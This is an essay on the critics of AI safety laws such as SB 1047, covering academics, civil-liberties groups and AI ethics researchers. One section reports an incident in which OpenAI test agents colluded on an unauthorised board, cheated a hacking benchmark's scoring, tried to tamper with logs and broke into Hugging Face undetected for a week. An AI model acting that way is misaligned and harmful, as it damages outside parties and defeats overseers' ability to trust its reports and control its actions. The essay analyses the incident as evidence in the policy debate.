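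Kapoor and Narayanan judged how extraordinary an intervention is by how far it acts on harms that have not yet occurred, restricts people not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They rated voluntary tests before release low on this scale and thought they could give defenders useful time. They now described export controls on chips as modest, but still doubted that the controls would delay dangerous capabilities by more than a few months. They feared a licensing system for models because they expected governments to keep tightening it. They compared it with the government's attempts in the 1990s to restrict encryption, a technology that later made online banking possible.

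They also acknowledged that resilience, their own proposal, requires many agencies, hospitals, schools and companies to act together, which the American government is bad at organising. They wrote that the government had not acted even on transparency, audits and protection for safety researchers, which both sides supported.

By July 2026 Narayanan had attached a condition to the whole framework, telling machine-learning researchers in Seoul that it held "unless and until" something broke the pattern, such as AI that rapidly improves itself (Narayanan 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). In November he and Kapoor founded a research group, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan 2026), they said that they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and would measure progress towards self-improvement. Their early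 results suggested that AI agents could not yet do open-ended research, since expert reviewers had clearly rejected the agents' papers.

### The fear for university research

Fei-Fei Li created ImageNet, the collection of labelled images that helped start the boom in neural networks. In an August 2024 article in *Fortune*, she warned that SB 1047 would harm academic research, small companies and open-source developers. University of California faculty and students made a similar argument in an open letter that month.

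Universities cannot afford to train frontier models, so their researchers study models that companies publish. Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal workings, retrain it and repeat another group's experiment. A company that sells access to a closed model usually allows none of this, and can withdraw the model during a study. If the bill had led Meta to stop publishing its largest models, academics would have lost the best models they could study, including for safety research.

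However, SB 1047 placed almost no duties on universities themselves. No university came near the bill's cost thresholds, and CalCompute would have given researchers low-cost computing power. Universities still faced the same indirect risk as startups, which depended on how Meta would have responded to the bill. That risk is a better reason to protect the release of tested models than to oppose testing them.

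Li did not object to all frontier safety rules. She asked for more public investment in academic AI, and after the veto she helped lead a group of experts that advised Governor Newsom. In its June 2025 report, the group favoured disclosure of safety practices, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and reporting of harmful incidents. It also argued that lawmakers could prepare for harms that nobody had yet observed, just as people can know that a nuclear weapon is dangerous without seeing one explode. This argument is closer to SB 1047's reasoning than to NetChoice's complaint that the harms were theoretical.

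### Mathematics and the Hugging Face break-in

Evidence since 2024 has weakened LeCun's claim the most. During 2026, AI systems helped to solve well-known open problems in mathematics. A long proof fails if one essential step is wrong, so these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that errors inevitably accumulate. LeCun could answer that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the work, and that the newest systems do much more than predict text. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. LeCun may still be right about learning from the physical world, but that no longer offers much reassurance about what these systems can do on a computer.

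Mathematical results do little to weaken the argument of *AI as Normal Technology*, because Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for sudden improvements in methods. Events at OpenAI in July 2026 are a harder test of it. On 8 July the company began giving tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work separately. Redwood Research, which investigated with the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 attacked Hugging Face.

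The investigators' account suggests that the agents were mostly trying to raise their scores. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that they found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheat. They also tried to tamper with logs. The report concludes that the main purpose of the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be to learn how the scoring worked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the break-in for a week.

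The misalignment harmed an outside company, so misalignment in general can no longer be called "speculative". The break-in also contradicts the 2025 essay's premise that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. Narayanan and Kapoor expected an unreliable system to fail in minor tests before it could do serious damage, but these agents did the damage during a test. OpenAI stated that the main model was an internal prototype it did not intend to release. There was no customer to prosecute for misuse, and a law that applied only to released products would not have covered the attack.

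Defenders of the essay can reasonably answer that the models were running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, so they might have behaved differently elsewhere, as the argument about context would predict. The essay also recommended monitoring and strict limits on access, both of which failed here. But this defence involves treating a developer's internal tests as a use of AI that needs safety rules. Frontier safety rules cover such tests, while a16z's "regulate use, not development" position was meant to exempt them. Researchers also told Axios that better security would not by itself prevent similar incidents as agents improved (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

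Narayanan and Kapoor warned in the essay that making models useless for hacking would hurt defenders, and this happened when Hugging Face had to turn to Chinese models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* attributes this to the Trump administration, which had made companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before release.

The break-in does not refute the argument about probabilities. It involved no mass casualties or permanent loss of control, and nobody can derive a percentage chance of extinction from one attack. But Narayanan and Kapoor define a speculative risk as one that observation can clarify, and this attack should make catastrophic misalignment look more plausible. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, went further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), calling the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

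OpenAI confined the investigation to events from 7 to 13 July, and the investigators could not run the main model themselves. Readers commenting on LessWrong under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* also complained that the investigators had relied heavily on an OpenAI model to read the transcripts, and that the same model had taken part in the attack. Others blamed ExploitGym, because perhaps 30 to 40 percent of its target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, which gave agents a reason to cheat. These are good reasons to be careful about the agents' motives, but not to doubt that the attack happened. The investigators' lack of access also supports the professors' concern for research, because outsiders cannot properly study a model that only its developer can run.

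### Scholarly authority and company ties

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that sceptics of catastrophic risk came together in 2024, especially over SB 1047. They acknowledged that some opponents were self-interested companies, but others were scholars and advocates of progress. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of these scholars and advocates thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority. Their objection gave the campaign a reason to oppose the bill that did not depend on profits.

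The academic sceptics also gave politicians someone to cite. When former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi came out against SB 1047 in August 2024, she cited Li's views and described her as one of the world's leading thinkers on AI. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he also announced advisory roles for Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their participation helped him present the veto as a search for better rules. But scholarly authority alone could not settle the matter, since Hinton and Bengio were at least as eminent and wanted him to sign.

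Several of the best-known academic opponents had business interests in AI. LeCun worked until the end of 2025 for Meta, which opposed the bill, and then left to found a company that develops an alternative to language models. Ng ran AI Fund, which builds and invests in startups, and had joined Amazon's board in April 2024. Li had founded World Labs, which announced $230 million in funding from a16z and other investors a month after her article. Kapoor is a senior fellow at Mozilla, which also opposed the bill. The other side also had financial backers, and Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2024 that much of the evidence on language models and biological weapons came from groups funded by a few effective altruist organisations.

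Such ties are a reason to check a claim, particularly a prediction readers must take on trust, such as Li's warning about what the bill would do to research. They do not make the claim false. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors is weak regardless of his work for Meta, and the calculation about forecasters would be correct even if Meta had paid for it. LeCun kept his view of language models after leaving Meta, so his job there cannot fully explain it, although his new company will profit if he is right.

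## Civil-liberties groups

Civil-liberties groups objected to the powers that frontier safety rules might give the government, while investors, companies and professors mostly objected to the rules' possible effects on innovation and research. The groups argued that publishing software, and perhaps a model's weights, is protected speech. They also feared that identity checks on people who rent computing power would threaten privacy, and that officials could abuse vague powers to shut models down. Trade associations borrowed some of these arguments, but many civil-liberties groups wanted strict rules on certain uses of AI.

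### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's letter on SB 1047

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a San Francisco nonprofit that defends privacy and free speech online. On 26 March 2024, EFF (2024) wrote to Senator Tom Umberg, whose Judiciary Committee was about to hear SB 1047, and gave its position as "support if amended".

EFF's first objection was to the bill's definitions. Under the March draft, a safety incident included a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user had requested, but the draft defined neither "sustained sequence" nor "unsafe behavior". It also listed several kinds of catastrophe and added other threats "of comparable severity", but didn't specify who would decide what was comparable. EFF feared that if few people understood how to comply, only the richest companies could operate. By June the bill no longer contained the phrase about unsafe behaviour,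 and the Assembly committee's text counted only incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The clause on comparable severity stayed in the bill to the end.

EFF was less accurate about criminal penalties. It wrote that developers would face them if their safety determinations proved wrong, and called this a harsh penalty for "failing to predict the future correctly". But the crime was perjury, which does not cover honest mistakes. Y Combinator made the same error three months later. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) lists the meaning of perjury among the points the bill's opponents misrepresented.

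EFF also quoted Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email example to argue that developers cannot control what people do with a model. Chamber of Progress used the same example in its own campaign and compared the bill to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang.

### Customer checks and shutdown powers

EFF's privacy objection concerned the companies that run large computing clusters. SB 1047 required them to "know your customer", a phrase from banking law. The June text, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in full, set out what an operator had to do when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model:

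- record the customer's identity, business purpose, email address, telephone number and means of payment, including card or account numbers
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer connected, with the date and time of each access
- keep records for seven years and give them to the Frontier Model Division or the Attorney General on request.

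The strongest part of the privacy objection is that the text did not mention a warrant. Officials could have learned who was training a large model, and when, without first persuading a judge that anyone had broken the law.

However, the checks would have affected very few people. The bill defined a computing cluster as one able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, the 10^26 operations needed to train a new covered model would take almost twelve days. A customer would have had to use the smallest regulated cluster for at least that long and spend over $100 million. Few individuals could do this, and a cloud company would want to know who was paying anyway. The objection is more convincing as a warning about precedent, because a later law could apply the same checks to much smaller customers.

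EFF also found it unclear how officials could demand that an operator shut down a model, and it warned of "troublesome government control" over models with perfectly legal uses. The June text partly addressed this by letting the Attorney General obtain a shutdown of a developer's model only through a court and only after harm or an imminent threat. But cluster operators still had to be able to cut off a customer's computing, and the committee deleted the words tying this ability to emergencies. The section on clusters did not specify who could order an operator to use it. The amendments therefore strengthened EFF's complaint about vagueness, at least as it applied to operators.

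### Why EFF was not simply an opponent

EFF asked the legislature to cut the bill down to CalCompute, the public computing cluster. It wanted the state to fund CalCompute fully so that the cluster would not depend on the companies it was meant to compete with. It also asked for an ongoing public comment process on the bill's rules to guard against industry capture.

This amendment would have removed every safety duty, so a supporter of SB 1047 could reasonably call EFF an opponent of the bill's main provisions. But it would be wrong to count EFF with the California Chamber of Commerce. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) did not include EFF among the nine opponents it listed for its April hearing. By June the Assembly committee listed 19 opponents and two more groups that would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it. It listed EFF under "support if amended," along with only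 one other group, Oakland Privacy, which campaigns locally against surveillance.

EFF's reasons also differed from those of the trade associations. It wrote that assessing a system's risks "is good practice and should be standard", and it objected that the focus on long-term catastrophe drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. A company hoping to avoid regulation would have little reason to raise that objection.

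EFF opposes AI bills outright when it rejects their central requirement. In a June 2026 letter marked "OPPOSE", EFF (2026) objected to A.B. 412, a California bill that would make developers list the copyrighted works in their training data. EFF said that compliance was impossible because nobody can reliably search for the owners of millions of online posts and photographs, and that the burden would entrench large companies. In the same letter, it supported "thoughtful transparency and accountability in AI".

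### The openness letter to the Commerce Department

On 25 March 2024, the day before it wrote to Umberg, EFF signed a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) had organised the letter because President Biden's executive order required the department to study models with publicly available weights, and officials were considering export controls on AI models.

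Twenty-three organisations and 24 academics signed the letter *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). The organisations included the National Fair Housing Alliance, which fights housing discrimination, and the consumer group Public Knowledge, but also Chamber of Progress, the R Street Institute and the startup group Engine. Narayanan and Kapoor signed, as did the security expert Bruce Schneier, but the American Civil Liberties Union did not. Mozilla (2024) quoted CDT's Kevin Bankston, who said the range of signatories showed how many communities had a stake in open models.

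The signatories asked the government to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond that of closed models and older tools. An open image generator makes disinformation easier, for example, but so do closed generators and Photoshop. They wanted a better measure of danger than computing power alone, and they wanted agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science to have a say alongside those responsible for national security. They conceded that openness can make risks worse, but even then they preferred that the government enforce civil-rights and trade law against specific harms rather than restrict the release of weights.

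None of this committed them to opposing frontier safety rules in general. The Open Technology Institute (2024), part of the think tank New America, signed the letter and in the same week asked for "common guardrails" and transparency rules for all foundation models, open and closed. Chamber of Progress, which also signed, was already fighting SB 1047.

How much the marginal-risk test would allow depends on the evidence, which in 2024 favoured openness. In its own comments to the department, CDT (2024) cited two experiments in which teams planned a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The RAND Corporation found no statistically significant difference between their plans. OpenAI found slight improvements with GPT-4, but they were not statistically significant. However, an insignificant result does not prove there is no effect, and experiments on early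 models are weak evidence about the far more capable ones available now.

CDT also pointed out that safeguards were fragile in closed models. Researchers had removed most of them from Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning each on fewer than 100 harmful examples. But CDT acknowledged that only the developer of a closed model can cut off someone who misuses it, as ElevenLabs did after someone used its voice generator to fake robocalls from Joe Biden.

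### Code as speech

The constitutional argument goes back to the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, with other researchers. The State Department told him he needed an export licence, and the rules counted posting software on the internet as export. Bernstein sued with EFF's backing, and the ACLU and CDT supported him in a joint brief.

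In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority held that source code is protected expression because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another precisely, as mathematicians use equations. It remains protected even though it also makes a computer do something. The majority also found that the licence was a prior restraint, meaning that the government could stop speech before publication instead of penalising it afterwards. American courts almost always reject prior restraints unless strict safeguards limit the censor. Here officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought publication inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They faced no deadline once they had referred a case to the President, and no court could review their decision.

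The ruling is narrower than people often suggest. The judges wrote that they "do not hold that all software is expressive", and they gave no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form that a computer runs. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought that exporting encryption code was more like conduct than speech, because most people want the code for what it does, not to read it. That September, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), the full Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the opinion never became binding precedent. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, did hold in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech.

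It is uncertain whether this reasoning extends to weights. CDT admitted that weights are not code and that nobody can read them directly, which may matter because the *Bernstein* judges relied on people's ability to read source code. But it also argued that weights are more expressive than encryption software because users can generate an enormous range of text and images with them. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that the reasoning does not extend to weights because they serve only as instructions to a machine. This is the better reading of *Bernstein*, since weights resemble object code, on which the judges declined to rule. As late as April 2026, *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) was still examining whether the Constitution protects weights.

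### Safety duties as rules on conduct

Even if weights are speech, a safety law may be constitutional. The government can regulate what software does if it has a good reason and does not restrict more speech than necessary. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that code for unlocking encrypted DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the code's function.

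Most of SB 1047's duties were easier to defend than that order. A developer would have had to secure its model, test it and plan for a shutdown whether it published the weights, sold access or kept the model for its own use. Similarly, applying the building code to a newspaper's printing plant isn't censorship. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, commentators who disagreed about the merits of SB 1047 agreed that the free-speech case against it was "quite weak".

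The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk is harder to classify, because it restricted a service if the company sold access to the model but restricted publication if the company published the weights. Developers didn't need permission to publish, and the Attorney General had to go to court to stop them, so the ban was not the kind of licence that the *Bernstein* judges rejected.

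A court that treated weights as speech would probably also ask whether the danger was real. CDT quoted the Sixth Circuit's statement that the government must show harms that are "real, not merely conjectural". The scientific dispute about catastrophic risk could therefore decide a constitutional case. California would have struggled to meet this standard in 2024. Meeting it for cyberattacks would be easier now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, although those agents ran on a company's private models, so the attack is little evidence of the danger of publishing weights.

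Disclosure rules raise a separate problem, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts have traditionally let the government require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, but another Lawfare article explains that recent decisions have made such laws harder to defend. CDT thought a rule would be legally safer if it covered factual matters, such as how a model functions, and had developers report to a regulator instead of the public. This objection now matters more than the one about prior restraint, because California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, relies mainly on disclosure and does not ban releases.

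### Existing law or new rules

The groups differ most over what should replace rules on models. CDT ranked possible rules from most to least likely to violate the First Amendment: licences required before publication, transparency requirements, compulsory risk assessments, and rules on particular uses. It argued that the government has broad authority over AI that helps decide who gets a job, a home or a loan, and can require audits and even restrict training data to prevent discrimination.

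The ACLU has also concentrated on AI used to make decisions about people. In March 2025 it filed a complaint alleging that an automated video interview HireVue supplied to Intuit had discriminated against a deaf Indigenous employee seeking promotion. The ACLU wants binding rules for such systems and, like CDT, opposed a federal ban on state AI laws that year.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, is more sceptical of new legislation. In slides from January 2026, its legislative counsel, John Coleman, advised Kentucky legislators to "avoid AI-specific regulatory regimes" and rely on existing law against fraud, defamation and discrimination. Coleman (2026) listed watermarks, labels, notices and risk assessments among the requirements that may compel speech, and noted that courts often strike down disclosure requirements that are subjective or too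 burdensome.

FIRE's advice resembles a16z's "regulate use, not development", but a16z was more open to new rules, including a compulsory "model facts" sheet and laws to fill gaps in existing ones. Both positions face the objection that penalties after a catastrophe come too late. CDT and the ACLU would accept far more regulation than FIRE, though mostly of a different kind from SB 1047.

These groups had free-speech objections, but they were not leading opponents of SB 53, California's next frontier bill. In its September 2025 summary, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named five organisations that opposed the bill or would oppose it unless it was amended. All five represented businesses.

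## AI ethics critics of existential risk

AI ethics critics put present harms first, such as wrongful arrests, biased decisions about housing and health care, and poorly paid data labelling. Many also reject warnings of human extinction, arguing that they distract from these harms, advertise the products of the companies that issue them, and come from an ideology with roots in eugenics. Some opponents of SB 1047 repeated the argument about distraction in 2024, although the critics wanted stricter regulation of the same companies.

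Two research organisations have put forward much of this argument. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after Google fired her. The AI Now Institute studies how AI affects society and how AI companies gain power.

### The reply to the pause letter

In 2021 Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the environmental impact and biases of large language models. The paper compares these models to parrots because they string likely words together without understanding them. According to Fortune (2023), it contributed to Google's decision to fire Gebru. The Future of Life Institute cited the paper in its March 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. The four authors objected three days later.

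In their reply, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish synthetic images from real ones, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these (PC Gamer, *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*). They complained that the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without payment, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

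They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds". They argued that such language makes people trust a program's answers too readily and blame the program for harm its makers caused.

Gebru and colleagues asked for regulation that would:

- make it clear when people are looking at synthetic media
- require companies to document and disclose their training data and the design of their models
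- make companies responsible for building safe tools and for what those tools produce
- protect people's rights against corporate decisions.

They also wanted the people most affected, such as migrants, gig workers and artists, to have a say. These demands went further than SB 1047 in some respects. The bill did not require developers to disclose their training data, and its civil penalties did not apply to everyday harms such as discriminatory decisions.

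AI Now's managing director, Sarah Myers West, made a similar complaint about the pause letter, saying that the focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now" (AI Now Institute, *Elon Musk and Several Other Technologists Call for a Pause*). Andrew Ng also rejected the letter that week, but he called a government pause "awful innovation policy". He thought the proposal would restrict companies too much, while the critics thought it would leave the companies' worst practices alone.

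### Warnings as advertising

When the heads of the leading laboratories signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, DAIR's Dylan Baker called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. A product that might end the world must be very powerful, so the warning may impress investors, customers and recruits. It may also help companies avoid questions about the products they already sell. AI Now Institute's *Sam Altman Sells Superintelligent Sunshine as Protestors Call for AGI Pause* reports that Myers West said executives like Sam Altman "position accountability right out into the future".

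In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of DAIR and Emily Bender questioned the evidence behind warnings of existential risk. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, but would not disclose that data, so nobody outside the company could check. Hanna and Bender accused "AI doomers" of citing such "junk science" and called companies' safety commitments to President Biden "toothless".

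Kate Brennan, Amba Kak and Myers West extended the argument to economic policy in AI Now's 2025 report, *Artificial Power*. Its opening section, *The AGI Mythology*, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. They argue that people can use the promise of AGI to justify almost any present harm. Their example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's effect on the climate because he thought people would never coordinate to solve climate change, but AGI might solve it. They argue that warnings about AGI have the same effect as promises, because a government that thinks AI is dangerous will want to build it before China does. They think these warnings also reduce the debate to whether AI development should speed up or slow down, leaving out what AI should be for and who should control it.

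The laboratories' behaviour since 2023 supports part of this. Altman signed the extinction statement, but a year later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which suggests that the company was more willing to endorse a warning than to accept a legal duty. However, companies can attract investment without warning of extinction. Nvidia has prospered while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls the idea nonsense.

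Later events have contradicted the critics' view of what AI can do. Hanna and Bender compared language models to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give vague answers at random, and denied that the models could reason. AI systems have since solved famous problems in mathematics and broken into Hugging Face. In 2025 AI Now cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. They may have been right, but the break-in showed that a system can be dangerous without being an AGI. The critics' principle that companies are responsible for the systems they build has held up better. OpenAI built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and Gebru and colleagues would hold it accountable whether or not the agents had aims of their own.

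### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offered an explanation of why so many people in the industry want to build AGI and also fear it. They trace both attitudes to a set of overlapping movements, which they call TESCREAL:

- transhumanism, whose followers want to enhance human beings with technology
- extropianism, an early and especially optimistic form of transhumanism
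- singularitarianism, the expectation that machines more intelligent than people will transform the world
- cosmism, whose modern followers hope to spread through space and merge with machines
- rationalism, an online movement devoted to reasoning better
- effective altruism
- longtermism, roughly the view that people in the far future matter as much as people alive today.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises Gebru and Torres's argument. They hold that transhumanism was developed by twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. The other movements, they say, grew out of transhumanism or share its members. They argue that today's movements share the eugenicists' preoccupation with IQ, and they quote discriminatory statements by leading figures. They also compare the movements to religions that promise paradise and apocalypse.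 On this account, someone can warn that AGI may kill everyone and still want to build it, because an AGI with the right values might solve all of humanity's problems. Billionaires sympathetic to these ideas have given the movements tens of billions of dollars, some of which helped to start the race for AGI.

Gebru and Torres object on practical grounds that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything. An engineer can test a tool for reading X-rays because its purpose is clear, but cannot list everything people might do with a general-purpose model. They therefore urge researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems". They also accuse companies of using the language of safety to present themselves as humanity's protectors while selling unsafe products.

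Gebru and Torres use the theory to condemn accelerationists as well as the people accelerationists call doomers. They name Marc Andreessen among the billionaires who share the utopian vision. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres's judgement that effective altruists and effective accelerationists imagine futures that are "more or less identical". Andreessen's firm could hardly use this argument against safety advocates without also accepting its criticism of Andreessen.

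In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan questions whether the label explains anything about Silicon Valley. Bristow and colleagues report a similar objection, that the acronym lumps together separate ideas, and note that its inventors are unsure how many AI developers hold those ideas. A bad origin also does not make a claim false, so the history of eugenics does not help decide whether Geoffrey Hinton is right about losing control of AI.

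That history is more useful for explaining why some researchers overlook certain harms. Bender suggested that elites worry about extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first". This may explain some people's priorities, but it doesn't show whether their fears are justified.

The objection about testing does not depend on the claims about eugenics, and it is a good reason to doubt anyone who calls a general-purpose model safe for every use. But it is weaker against SB 1047, which would have required developers to test for a short list of catastrophes. A developer can test whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon without predicting everything else people might ask it.

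### Whether the critics joined the opposition

There is no sign that AI Now or DAIR formally opposed SB 1047 or a similar bill. Neither was among the registered opponents of SB 1047 in June 2024 or the business groups that opposed SB 53. Neither signed the letter against New York's RAISE Act in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, whose signatories were eight trade groups and think tanks and Neil Chilson. Accountable Tech, which campaigns against harmful practices by technology companies, supported both SB 1047 (Accountable Tech, 2024) and the RAISE Act (Accountable Tech, 2025).

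In March 2024 AI Now signed a letter about the federal AI Safety Institute, which was writing guidance under Biden's executive order. Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) lists the ACLU, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and a labour federation's technology institute among the other signatories. The signatories asked the institute to keep a broad definition of "AI safety" and not to let newer concerns overshadow known harms. They wanted it to do more and did not ask it to drop its work on catastrophic risks.

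AI ethics critics supplied an argument that opponents of SB 1047 used. TechYes' *California SB 1047 AI Safety Bill Passed State Assembly* names OpenAI, Anthropic, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Democratic members of Congress Zoe Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi as critics of the bill, and lists an excessive focus on catastrophic harms among their objections. Lofgren complained in a letter to Senator Wiener that the bill addressed hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes.

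Lofgren's complaint is a reason to pass more laws. It would justify rejecting SB 1047 only if a law on catastrophes made laws on discrimination or deepfakes less likely, and nothing in the bill prevented the legislature from passing those too. The California Chamber also argued that the law should punish misuse and not regulate development, which would rule out most of what Gebru and her co-authors had asked for.

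There is no evidence that the investors or trade groups paid these critics or coordinated with them. The closest connection is the Mozilla statement on openness, which both Amba Kak and Anjney Midha signed.

The table compares what the critics wanted with a16z's positions and the final text of SB 1047. The critics' column combines the reply to the pause letter, the TESCREAL paper and AI Now's view of federal law.

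| | AI ethics critics | Andreessen Horowitz | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for harm | Companies, for whatever their products generate | People who break the law with AI | Developers, for catastrophic harm |
| What developers disclose | Training data and model design | A short "model facts" sheet | A redacted safety protocol |
| State laws on AI development | Congress should leave states free to be stricter | Congress should take the lead | Was itself a state law |
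| General-purpose models | Build systems for defined tasks instead | Build as fast as possible | Write a safety plan before training, and test before release |

SB 1047 was closer to the critics' position on responsibility and disclosure than to the investors'. A critic could reasonably have called the bill too weak or aimed at the wrong harms, but the investors wanted developers to have hardly any duties. Although both groups opposed the safety advocates, they agreed on almost no policies.

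Federal law divides them even more sharply. AI Now Institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* warns against a national law that would require basic disclosures and stop states from demanding more. The institute considers such weak regulation as harmful as none, because it would make the industry look well regulated while companies carried on as before. Many of the business groups that opposed SB 1047 would have welcomed such a law.

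### Experiments on distraction

The claim that talk of extinction distracts people can be tested, at least among the public. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

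Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

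The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the headlines' effect on those ratings.

| Rating of immediate harms | First measurement | June 2024, 4,800 people |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 in February, significant | +0.12, not significant |
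| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 in May, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 in May, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

"Significant" here means significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses, since testing many makes a chance result more likely. Only the May result for impact fits the distraction claim, and it did not recur in the larger June study. Based on the June figures, any reduction the headlines caused in the perceived impact of immediate harms was probably no more than 0.2 points out of ten. In every group in June, people also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

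This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about discrimination or job losses. But participants could rate every danger highly, while legislators have limited time and foundations have limited money. Participants also answered soon after reading five short texts, whereas the critics were worried about years of press coverage, conferences and lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

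### Money and legislation

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decisions, cites $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy gave to safety research, and DAIR cites a cryptocurrency billionaire's $665 million donation to the Future of Life Institute. These gifts count as a distraction only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. Donors who care mainly about extinction might instead have spent it on preventing pandemics or nuclear war, or not given it at all. The gifts may still give safety groups more influence over officials than DAIR or AI Now has, which is a reasonable complaint even if no money was diverted.

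California's catastrophic-risk bill, SB 1047, did not stop legislators from acting on present harms. In the same 2024 session, they also passed a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and another on labelling AI-generated media. Newsom signed both, and both resemble what Gebru and colleagues had requested a year earlier. A bill against discrimination by automated decision systems failed, but it had strong business opponents. Nobody can know what legislators would have done with the time they spent on SB 1047.

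A 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Attention on existential risk from AI*, examined five kinds of evidence and found some reason to think that the new attention to existential risk had not reduced resources for present harms, though it described none of the evidence as conclusive. The claim that existential risk distracts from present harms has nevertheless remained popular. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the existential-risk thesis an "ideological distraction" from the growing power of companies that profit from surveillance, and adds that a speculative bubble in AI investment has inflated the thesis.

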